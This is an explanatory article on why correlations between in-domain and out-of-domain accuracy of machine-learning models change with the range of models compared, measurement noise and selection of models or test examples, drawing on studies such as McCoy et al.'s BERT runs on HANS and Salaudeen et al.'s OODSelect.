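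Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team extended the audit to text with CivilComments, a dataset of two million comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern there too. This agrees with the trade-off that Teney and colleagues saw on the same comments. But they saw it clearly only when they fine-tuned the whole language model, and barely saw it when they trained a last layer on frozen features. An auditor's conclusion about a dataset may therefore depend on which models they plot.

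Other researchers had also found that the usual benchmarks cover different kinds of shift unevenly. *OoD Bench* (2022) measured the diversity and correlation shifts that Teney and colleagues mention, and found that one of the two dominated each benchmark. It also found that training methods that did well on one kind had limitations on the other. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the team that built NICO++, a collection of 200,000 images, measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found that those datasets covered only a narrow range of these shifts.

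Salaudeen's team advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without a positive linear relation between in-domain and out-of-domain performance. If a well-specified benchmark cannot have a strong relation of this kind, then finding one is enough to reject a benchmark. But a benchmark without one may still be poorly specified, because noise in the test set can hide the relation, as it may partly do for Camelyon17.

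### Are mild shifts the normal case?

The audited benchmarks may still be realistic. Stanford HAI describes misspecified benchmarks as representing an "ideal setting", where no association in the training data harms performance out of domain, but that setting could also be an ordinary one. When a developer trains a classifier on one year's satellite images and applies it to the next year's, or moves it from one set of camera traps to another, most cues may keep most of their predictive value. A dataset that can't test whether a method ignores spurious features can still be a fair sample of the data classifiers are used on.

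The audit partly supports Wenzel and colleagues on how common the negative relation is. It examined datasets that researchers had assembled to study distribution shift, some from real applications, and in most of them out-of-domain performance still rose with in-domain performance. Excluding those datasets is reasonable when comparing methods for ignoring spurious features, but it would be a mistake when estimating how often the negative relation occurs, because the remaining datasets would have been selected for lacking a positive one.

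Benchmarks are still a skewed sample of deployment conditions. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, describes a classifier that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the positive X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A classifier that looks for the tube can miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. If a second hospital supplied X-rays of patients at the same stage of treatment, those would also show tubes, and accuracy at the two hospitals could be perfectly correlated across models. A benchmark that only changes the hospital would miss the harmful shift, which comes from using the classifier earlier in a patient's care.

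Pretraining may also make the shifts in these experiments milder than they look. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test domain, and suggests self-supervised pretraining, which uses no human labels, as a better starting point for evaluation. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned only networks pretrained on ImageNet, so a network fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs had already seen over a million photographs. Developers who start from the same networks get the same advantage only if the new domain resembles something in the pretraining data.

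## What does a restricted range of in-domain scores do to the correlation?

Wenzel et al. and Teney et al. plotted models over different ranges of in-domain accuracy. Changing the range can change the correlation even when the underlying relation between in-domain and out-of-domain scores stays the same. Psychologists call the effect of a narrow range "range restriction", and it distorts studies of entrance tests.

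### Entrance tests

Suppose a law school wants to know how well its entrance test predicts first-year grades. Gross and Fleischman (1983) explain in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the school has test scores for every applicant but grades only for those it admitted. Most admitted students have high scores, so differences in score explain little of the variation in their grades. The test might still distinguish strong students from weak ones very well across all applicants.

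*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses real scores from 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. The correlation between the two scores was 0.66 in the whole group and 0.43 among people with SAT scores above 1200. The standard deviation of SAT scores in this higher-scoring group was 0.51 times that of the whole group.

The chapter credits Karl Pearson with the first formula for correcting such a correlation, in 1903. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* calls this formula Thorndike Case 2, after Robert Thorndike. He also edited *Problems and Techniques* (1947), a research report of the US Army Air Forces' aviation psychology programme.

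### The formula

Let *x* be the score that decides who is in the sample and *y* the outcome. For models, these are ID and OOD accuracy. Suppose that in the full population *y* = *a* + *bx* plus random scatter, and that the scatter has the same standard deviation *s* everywhere. If *S* is the standard deviation of *x*, the full-range correlation is

$$R = \frac{bS}{\sqrt{b^2S^2 + s^2}}.$$

Choosing cases by *x* alone shrinks *S* to *uS*, where *u* is the ratio of the restricted standard deviation to the full one. The slope *b* and the scatter *s* stay the same. Replacing *S* with *uS* and rewriting the result in terms of *R* gives the restricted correlation:

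$$r = \frac{Ru}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + R^2u^2}}.$$

For the SAT and ACT scores, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41, close to the observed 0.43. If the correlation across the full range of models is 0.9, and we keep only models whose ID scores have one-tenth of the full spread, the formula gives 0.09/√(0.19 + 0.0081), or about 0.20.

| Full-range correlation | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.25 | *u* = 0.1 |
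|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9975 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The top row matches the strength of the line that Miller and colleagues fitted between scores on CIFAR-10 and its remake (*R*² = 0.995). A correlation that high is still easy to see when the in-domain scores cover only a tenth of their range, but a correlation of 0.9, which most readers would call strong, almost disappears.

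The low correlation is correct for the restricted range. Suppose both scores are roughly normal and a developer compares two models drawn at random. The model with the higher ID score also has the higher OOD score 86% of the time when the correlation is 0.9, but only 56% of the time when it is 0.20. A developer choosing among the top few models should expect something close to 56%. It would be wrong to conclude from this that ID accuracy is also nearly useless for telling good models from poor ones.

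A sample can also have too wide a range. If researchers keep only the models with the highest and lowest scores, *u* rises above 1 and the correlation grows. *Direct Selection* has an example with *u* = 1.26, which would raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.59. Adding many barely trained models to a plot can have the same effect.

### What narrowing does to the sign and the slope

The formula assumes a straight line, constant scatter around it and selection on the ID score alone. Under these conditions *r* has the same sign as *R*, because *u* is positive. Gross and Fleischman point out that the slope and the scatter are then the same in the selected group as in the full one. Narrowing the range therefore weakens a positive correlation but does not make it negative, except by chance in a small sample. The estimated slope becomes less certain but not biased.

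If the relation is curved, restricting the range of ID scores can change the sign of the correlation. In some of the Camelyon17 plots, OOD performance rises to a peak and then falls as ID performance increases, so the correlation is negative among models near the top of the ID range, though it may be positive across the whole plot.

Selecting on both the predictor and the outcome also breaks the assumptions. In the textbook chapter, the correlation dropped to 0.25 when the sample included only people with SAT scores above 1200 and ACT scores above 29. Something similar happens when a survey of models includes only those that did well in both domains.

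### Noise in the scores

A test set is a sample, so a model's measured accuracy differs somewhat from its true accuracy in that domain. For a model with 84% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0037,$$

or 0.37 percentage points. A 95% interval then extends about 0.7 points either way, which can cover the whole spread between similar models.

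Random errors in the scores weaken a correlation, an effect called attenuation. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the models. If the errors in the two domains are independent, the measured correlation is about the true one multiplied by √(ρ_ID ρ_OOD), where ρ_ID and ρ_OOD are the reliabilities of the in-domain and out-of-domain scores.

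Suppose the ID scores have an error of 0.2 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the reliability is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. If that standard deviation is only 0.1 points, the reliability is 0.2, and even a perfect relation would give a correlation of at most 0.45.

Errors in the ID scores also flatten the fitted slope, multiplying it by ρ_ID, while errors in the OOD scores only make the slope less certain. The earlier result that narrowing the range leaves the slope unbiased holds when researchers select a narrow group from a wide one by measured ID score, because leaving out the other models doesn't change the line that predicts OOD accuracy from that score. But models often have similar scores because researchers trained them in similar ways. The true differences between them are then small while the errors are as large as ever, so the slope shrinks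 towards zero.

Noise can also create a correlation. CIFAR-10-C consists of altered copies of the test images used to measure the in-domain score, so a model that happens to do well on those images may score higher both in-domain and out-of-domain.

### Models scored on the same examples

The 0.37-point error is the wrong one for comparing two models on the same test set, because if the set happens to be hard, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. That difference depends only on the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

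In an invented example, two models have 84.0% and 84.5% accuracy on the same 10,000 examples. If researchers treated the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.52 points, so the half-point gap could easily be luck. A paired comparison uses only the examples that exactly one model gets right. If there are 700 of them, the better model is right on 375 and the other on 325. The difference of 50 has a standard error of about √700, or 26, so the evidence is suggestive. If there are only 100, the split is 75 to 25 and the standard error is about 10, so the same half-point gap is very unlikely to be luck.

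Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the spread between reruns is real. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The usual binomial formula predicts 0.23 points, which is too high because the networks mostly get the same images right.

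Jordan's own formula subtracts the noise image by image. If ε*ᵢ* is the share of runs that misclassify image *i*, and *n* is the number of test images, the variance in true accuracy is about

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{variance of the test scores} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The sum alone predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of what he observed. The remaining variance implies a standard deviation of 0.033 points in true accuracy, so the reliability of the scores is about 0.05. Even if true ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy perfectly, the measured correlation across these seeds could not exceed about 0.22.

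A simpler test gave the same result. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on one half. On the other half, those networks beat the average by 0.02 points.

Noise does not always dominate. The table gives his estimates for other networks, including two sizes of Google's language model BERT, each of which he fine-tuned 1,000 times.

| Network | Standard deviation of test scores | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
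|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT, base size | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, large size | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After short training, or with the large BERT model, a lucky-looking seed often really is better.

Jordan also trained 1,000 ImageNet networks. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Even with perfect measurements, a plot of their sketch accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy would be close to a vertical line. Jordan does not know why the spread is larger on the sketches.

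### How little a few models show

A correlation also has sampling error, which depends on the number of models. The usual way to find its confidence interval is to transform *r* into *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. For *r* = −0.5 and ten models, *z* is −0.549 and its standard error is 0.378. The 95% interval for *z* is −1.29 to 0.19, which converts back to −0.86 to 0.19 for the correlation.

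| Models | 95% interval when *r* = −0.5 | 95% interval when *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.86 to 0.19 | −0.49 to 0.74 |
| 30 | −0.73 to −0.17 | −0.17 to 0.52 |
| 100 | −0.63 to −0.34 | 0.00 to 0.38 |

If the correlation across ten models is −0.5, out-of-domain performance could still either fall steeply or rise slightly as in-domain performance improves. When a narrower range of in-domain scores has reduced a correlation from 0.9 to 0.2, nearly 100 models are needed to show any relation.

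These intervals assume that the models are independent draws from a population. Ten checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so they carry less information than ten separate runs.

*Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) reports both problems in research on programs that predict how people will rate the quality of speech and images. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, the coefficients became stable only with about 100 points or more, but many of the field's databases have 30 to 60 test conditions. When the simulated points were split into three equal groups along the horizontal axis, the coefficients within the groups differed substantially from 0.80. For normally distributed scores, the restriction formula gives about 0.58 in the outer thirds and 0.31 in the middle one.

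### A hundred BERTs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied models with nearly identical in-domain scores. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

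The OOD data was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Guessing gives 50% on HANS.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | below 0.5 points |
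| HANS, word-overlap shortcut is right | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 point |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut is wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The runs varied widely on only one of the six main categories in HANS. On the other five, they were fairly consistent, and in some cases consistently bad.

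Much of the small MNLI spread may be due to chance. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples, so at most 6.9% of the examples can contribute to the difference in their accuracy. By the paired calculation, that difference has a standard error of up to 0.27 points. Noise of that size could spread 100 equally good models over about 0.9 points, compared with the observed range of 1.2 points.

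The spread in HANS scores reflects systematic differences between the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study that grouped the same 100 models by whether their weights lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. This produced essentially the same two groups as sorting by score on the word-overlap examples. The higher-scoring group used syntax, while the other used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

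MNLI accuracy could explain very little of this difference. Even if each extra point on MNLI came with two extra points on HANS, the full MNLI range would account for only 2.4 of the 50 points between the best and worst runs. Because that range is so narrow, the 100 runs give almost no evidence about models whose MNLI accuracies range from, for example, 70% to 90%. Across that wider range, HANS accuracy could rise, stay flat or fall as MNLI accuracy increases. McCoy and colleagues did show that models with the same architecture and training set can all score about 84% on MNLI and still differ widely on HANS.

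### One training length

Teney and colleagues replotted their Camelyon17 results to show how a falling trend can disappear. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs (100 out of 1,000) and plotted all ten networks together. The dots then formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found.

Fixing the training length in this replot also reduces the variation in ID accuracy, even though the selection is on training length and not on ID accuracy itself. *Indirect Selection*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives a formula for this case. If ρ is the correlation between training length and ID accuracy, fixing the length leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the spread in ID accuracy, or 31% when ρ = 0.95.

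Combining the networks also adds scatter, and this may matter more because OOD accuracy varies far more between networks than with training length. Suppose that within each network OOD accuracy falls by exactly one point for each point of ID accuracy, that ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the networks' OOD levels have a standard deviation of 7 points. The correlation is then −1 within each network but −0.5/√(0.25 + 49), or about −0.07, across the combined plot, even with every training length included.

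So range restriction is only part of why the trend vanished. Teney and colleagues recommend analysing each network separately, because a network's overall level can hide what happens during training. Subtracting each network's average from both of its scores before combining them would also work.

### Dogs in the wrong places

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, such as beaches and jungles. Breed and place are correlated in the training pictures, but those correlations don't hold in the test pictures. The team compared six training methods on six versions of the task. All the methods scored 98% to 99% in domain, while their average OOD accuracy ranged from 60.57% for IRM to 71.93% for a method that makes features from different training environments more alike. The first version of the paper reports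 "no correlation" between in-domain and OOD performance.

Teney and colleagues call such statements "factually correct but misleading", because the experiment could not have detected a correlation. Lynch and colleagues had chosen the training settings by validation accuracy in the training domains. This excluded settings with lower ID accuracy, so the comparison covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues object on similar grounds to a comparison of image networks that kept only the models with the best ID accuracy and trained each network for a fixed, large number of epochs.

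The small number of methods supports their criticism. With six models, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval from −0.81 to 0.81.

The range from 98% to 99% is somewhat wider than it looks, though. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, and on the probit scale it is as large a step as going from 84% to about 90%. On that scale, the range is about five times as wide as the one across the 100 BERT models. But the paper doesn't report a separate ID score for each method, so readers cannot check for a trend within the range.

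The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that ID accuracy gives little help in choosing among methods a developer has already tuned for it, although the choice can change average OOD accuracy by 11 points.

### Checks before reading a trend

Researchers should first look at the spread of the ID scores and its ratio to the error in those scores. They can estimate the error from the examples on which the models differ, or split the ID test set in half and see whether the models that do well on one half also do well on the other. If they do not, the plot cannot show how OOD accuracy depends on ID accuracy. Ragano and colleagues propose a stricter rule for their own field, counting only pairs of items whose human ratings clearly differ. A similar rule could leave out pairs of models whose ID scores are too close to rank.

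Studies should also report a slope and an interval with the correlation. The slope is easier to compare between studies with different ranges, if the in-domain scores are reliable. A slope of 0.8 with an interval from 0.6 to 1.0 is evidence that out-of-domain scores rise with in-domain scores, even when *r* is low. An interval from −3 to 4 means the range was too narrow to tell whether they rise or fall.

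Widening the range of in-domain scores is better than correcting for a restricted range afterwards. Researchers can add models with less training, less data or different settings and check whether they continue the old trend. Teney and colleagues widened the range by training diverse classifiers on the tissue images. However, models trained with a new method form a new population, which may follow a different line. Varying one factor at a time makes such a change easier to notice.

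Correcting the correlation means running the restriction formula backwards:

$$R = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2/u^2}}.$$

This correction magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose the correlation *r* across 30 models is 0.2 and *u* is 0.1. The corrected correlation is 0.90, but the interval for *r* runs from −0.17 to 0.52, and correcting its two ends gives −0.87 to 0.99, which covers almost every possible correlation.

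The correction also depends on the assumptions about the line, the scatter and the selection. Gross and Fleischman tested it on the school test scores of 913 children, using six sets of data in which the relation was curved or the scatter uneven. When selection did not depend on *x* alone, the corrected value could be wrong by as much as 37%, even with 70% of the children still in the sample. The corrected value was usually closer to the true correlation than the uncorrected one. In one set, however, it was further away in almost every case, because the curve became steeper and the scatter smaller at high scores, so the correction overshot.

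The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can also get steeper as accuracy rises when both are measured in plain percentages. If every OOD probit is the ID probit minus 0.5, one extra percentage point of ID accuracy brings about 0.9 points of OOD accuracy near 50%, 1.7 near 90% and 2.8 near 99%. A correction based on the best models would then tend to exaggerate the full-range correlation. Researchers who want to correct for range restriction should do so on the probit scale, and only after checking on a wider set of models that the relation is linear there.

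## Can the choice of models or test examples reverse the trend?

Comparing only models with similar in-domain scores weakens a straight-line trend but doesn't reverse it. The trend can reverse if the models are instead alike in some other way, because an in-domain score combines the effects of several differences between models. A researcher who compares many kinds of network and another who compares ten versions of one network may therefore correctly find opposite trends on the same two test sets.

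### Skill and reliance

In the cow-and-camel example, a model's ID accuracy was *c* + *p*(*s* − *c*) and its OOD accuracy was *c* + *p*(*t* − *c*). The model's skill, *c*, is its accuracy when it uses the outline, and its reliance, *p*, is the share of pictures on which it follows the background. The background's reliability is *s* in domain and *t* out of domain. The models in that example differed in skill or in reliance, but not both. In this section, both vary.

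For small differences Δ*c* and Δ*p* from the average model,

$$\Delta\text{ID} \approx (1-p)\,\Delta c + (s-c)\,\Delta p, \qquad \Delta\text{OOD} \approx (1-p)\,\Delta c - (c-t)\,\Delta p.$$

More skill raises both scores. When *s* > *c* > *t*, more reliance raises the ID score and lowers the OOD score. If skill and reliance vary independently, multiplying the two expressions and averaging over the models gives

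$$\text{Cov}(\text{ID},\text{OOD}) \approx (1-p)^2\,\text{Var}(c) - (s-c)(c-t)\,\text{Var}(p).$$

The approximation leaves out only the product Var(*c*)Var(*p*), which is tiny here. The sign depends on whether the first term is larger than the second. Suppose the average model has a skill of 75% and a reliance of 20%, the background is right 90% of the time in domain and 10% out of domain, and reliance has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

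| Standard deviation of skill | Standard deviation of ID accuracy | Correlation of ID and OOD accuracy | OOD change per extra ID point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8.1 points | +0.65 | +0.8 |
| 3.9 points | 3.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 2.2 points | −0.49 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 points | −1 | −4.3 |

All four rows have the same shift and the same average model. The narrower range of ID scores does not explain the change of sign. If a researcher kept only models from the first population with similar ID scores, so that their standard deviation was 2.2 points, the restriction formula would give a correlation of +0.22. Keeping models with similar skill instead gives −0.49, because it removes the differences in skill that made both scores rise together.

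Both trends can exist in one set of models. Suppose the set contains many families of network, with a standard deviation in skill of 9.8 points between family averages and 2 points within each family. The two variances add up to the variance in the first row, so the correlation across the whole set is +0.65, while a family with an average skill of 75% has a correlation of −0.49. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A developer choosing between families should go by the correlation across the whole set, but one tuning a network from the 75% family would do worse out of domain by picking the highest ID score. The negative correlation weakens as a family's average skill rises. At 85% it is only −0.09, because a background that is right 90% of the time can add little.

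These figures are illustrative, and in real models skill and reliance on the background may be correlated. If the more skilled models rely more on the background, the covariance in this example is lower than the formula gives, and if they rely on it less, the covariance is higher. Teney and colleagues found a milder case in real tissue-image classifiers. Within most networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and combining the networks hid that trend but did not reverse it.

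### Curves that change direction

When the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain performance is a curve, the trend depends on which part of the curve the chosen models cover. The tissue-image plots, for example, rise and then fall. Teney and colleagues also point to bell-shaped curves in a paper by Ramé and colleagues on reusing fine-tuned models.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found a curve that bends the other way. They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, one for every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Each dataset has a majority group and a minority group, such as pictures taken indoors and outdoors. In three datasets the group is linked to the label. For example, in one of them 88% of the cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors. In the other three, the minority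 group is rarer but not linked to the label. Only the mix of groups changes out of domain, for example from 90% majority and 10% minority to half and half.

Where the group was linked to the label, plotting accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority group produced a clear curve, which Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". According to the project's website, *On the Nonlinear Correlation of ML Performance between Data Subpopulations* (2023), models that do better overall may do worse on the minority group before a turning point. Beyond that point, accuracy on the two groups rises together. A researcher who looked only at the best models would see a rising trend and miss that the two accuracies can move in opposite directions among weaker models.

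A loss on the minority group does not always show up in OOD accuracy. With the mix above,

$$\text{ID} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \text{OOD} = 0.5M + 0.5m,$$

where *M* is accuracy on the majority group and *m* is accuracy on the minority group. If *m* falls by *k* points for each point that *M* gains, ID accuracy changes by 0.9 − 0.1*k* points and OOD accuracy by 0.5 − 0.5*k*. The relation between ID and OOD accuracy is therefore negative only when *k* is between 1 and 9. If the minority group loses half a point for each point the majority gains, OOD accuracy still rises by a quarter of a point.

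The curve appeared at each training length, in pretrained networks and in networks trained from scratch, and under IRM and two other methods designed for distribution shift. The probit transform straightened the relation in datasets where the minority group was merely rare, but not where it was linked to the label. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of this link directly with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of things that move by air or by land. They kept the size of each class and group fixed, and changed only how strongly being a vehicle or an animal correlated with the label. A stronger link bent the curve more sharply, which is good evidence that the link causes the bend in these data.

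Liang and colleagues' theory explains the bend less well. It assumes that once the label is known, the picture does not depend on the group, which rules out any use of the background. Accuracy can still differ between the groups because they contain different mixes of classes. Suppose 88% of the indoor pictures show cats and 88% of the outdoor ones show dogs. A model that is right on 90% of cats and 70% of dogs then scores 87.6% indoors and 72.4% outdoors without using the background. Liang and colleagues suggest that different models might act like one model with different thresholds for answering "cat", which would place them on an ROC curve. Some of the conflict between groups may well come from models favouring one class. But an ROC curve normally bows towards high accuracy on both classes, so in this example outdoor accuracy would rise and then fall as indoor accuracy increased, which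 is the reverse of the curve they found.

The link between group and label also biases a method for estimating OOD accuracy without labels. Baek and colleagues proposed inferring the line from how often pairs of models agree in each domain. When Liang and colleagues tried this on the three datasets with a link, the estimates were too high, probably because the backgrounds led the models to make the same mistakes, so they agreed when they were wrong.

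### Selecting on a combined score

Selecting models by their scores can create a negative relation between ID and OOD performance. If a survey includes only models with a high total of ID and OOD scores, a model with a modest ID score is included only if its OOD score is high, and vice versa. Among the included models, the two scores therefore tend to move in opposite directions.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if both scores are standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ. Their sum has variance 2(1 + ρ), their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ), and the two are independent. Selecting on the sum reduces its variance to a fraction *k* and leaves the difference alone. The correlation among the selected models is

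$$r = \frac{k(1+\rho)-(1-\rho)}{k(1+\rho)+(1-\rho)}.$$

For the top half of the models, *k* is 0.36, and for the top tenth it is 0.17.

| Correlation among all models | Top tenth by ID score alone | Top half by total score | Top tenth by total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | +0.23 | +0.04 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.21 |

In this calculation, no feature helps performance in one domain and harms it in the other, so the negative values come entirely from the selection. They still describe the selected models correctly, but they are not evidence that raising a model's ID score would lower its OOD score. The risk of this selection effect is greatest when researchers choose models from the top of a leaderboard that averages several tests.

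### Two reasoning benchmarks

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the correlation between two benchmarks changed sign depending on which models were compared. They used real scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their average on six tests. The two benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about short stories. Because they are not an ID/OOD pair, the result is not evidence about distribution shift.

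| Models | Number | Spearman correlation | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the leaderboard | 4,576 | about +0.5 | +0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |
| Subset with published scores on each subtask | 188 | −0.635 | −0.625 |
| – 14 to 35 billion parameters | 111 | −0.682 | |
| – above 35 billion parameters | 50 | −0.298 | |

Sha and Zhao attribute the change of sign largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two sets, but their controls are evidence against this. If size differences had produced the positive correlation in the full set, it should have become negative once size was held constant, but it only fell to +0.32. In the subset, holding size constant barely changed the correlation. The correlation was also positive in all seven subpopulations of the leaderboard that they checked, some of them defined by size.

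The better explanation is that the 188 models are unusual in some other way. Sha and Zhao note that well-known models are over-represented among them, and suggest that selection or training style may have contributed. Selection on overall performance could have had a large effect. If the 188 were the models with the highest total on the two tests, and both scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 across all models would become about −0.43 among the 188. Nobody chose the subset by that rule, though, and the measured correlation is even more negative. Differences in training could explain the rest of the difference, if some developers trained their models mainly for mathematics and others did not.

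Averaging the scores doesn't resolve such a conflict. Sha and Zhao prove that when two scores have correlation ρ, no positively weighted average of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For the 188 models, that limit is 0.42. Even in the full set, the model with the best average on the six tests ranked 441st on MATH.

### Choosing test examples

The trend in a scatter plot depends on the choice of test examples as well as the choice of models. OOD accuracy is an average over test examples, so if the test set is divided into groups, the overall slope against ID accuracy is the average of the groups' slopes, weighted by group size. Suppose that for each extra point of ID accuracy, accuracy falls by 0.2 points on 77% of the OOD examples and rises by 2.8 points on the other 23%. Overall OOD accuracy then rises by about half a point, so the plot shows a rising line.

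Kaplun and colleagues had already found one such hidden group, as Teney and colleagues mention. Classifiers with higher ID accuracy did worse on this set of pictures, called CIFAR-10-Neg. Salaudeen and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called OODSelect, which works in four steps.

1. Train many different models on the ID data, and record each one's ID accuracy and its right and wrong answers on the OOD examples.
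2. Choose how many OOD examples, *S*, the subset should contain.
3. Give each OOD example *j* a weight *sⱼ* between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

4. Measure the correlation on the selected examples with models that played no part in the selection.

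The first term is Pearson's correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. The second is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*. The weights range between 0 and 1 because searching every possible subset would be impractical. The team used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose between versions of the selection and the last 20% for the reported results.

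Their most striking case is chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 networks on four collections of X-rays to detect any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. Across the networks, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was +0.86. On a subset of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the total), they report a correlation of −0.60 in a plot but −0.46 in their full list of results. The negative correlation is much stronger on smaller subsets (−0.97 on 40,000 X-rays) and disappears at 60,000 (−0.02).

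The table gives the largest subset on which they count the relation as negative, which requires a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Pearson, all examples | Largest negative subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | +0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | +0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | +0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
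| VLCS, everyday objects | +0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | +0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, camera traps | +0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | +0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers among the models do not drive the results, because Spearman's rank correlation leads to the same conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation on these subsets is positive, so a minority of extreme models probably produced the negative Pearson values.

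### Does the search create the result?

An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find them, so the controls matter more than the correlations. With enough examples to choose from, for example, a search can always find some that the stronger models got wrong by chance. Those errors would not recur in new models, but the negative correlations also appeared in models that the team had held out. They weakened but did not disappear when the held-out models came from different architecture families. Chance differences between models therefore do not plausibly explain the large subsets of X-rays and comments.

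Random subsets are a weaker control because they test only whether a smaller test set reverses the trend by itself. It did not on 55,000 randomly chosen X-rays, where the correlation was +0.84, almost the same as on the full set.

Wrong labels are a more serious worry. A better model is more likely to identify a mislabelled X-ray correctly and so be marked wrong. This would produce a negative relation that also holds in new models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation on the examples that models most often misclassified, which should include many of the mislabelled ones.

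| Number of X-rays | OODSelect | Most often misclassified | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.00 | +0.66 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | −0.44 | +0.84 |
| 25,000 | −0.98 | +0.08 | +0.84 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | +0.84 | +0.84 |

The exact zeros for the smallest subsets probably mean that almost every model got every example wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. With 7,500 X-rays, selecting for difficulty alone gives a moderately negative relation, too weak to explain the −0.98, and with 25,000 it gives no negative relation. For images from hospital 5, however, the Spearman correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 most often misclassified and +0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose. In that dataset, the hardest images show the more consistent reversal, so wrong labels or general difficulty remain possible explanations.

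A preference for one class could also produce a negative subset. If networks with higher ID accuracy answered "abnormal" more readily, they would do worse on normal X-rays, and the algorithm could select those. It did not favor normal X-rays much, since they made up 39% of the selected X-rays and 38% of the full set.

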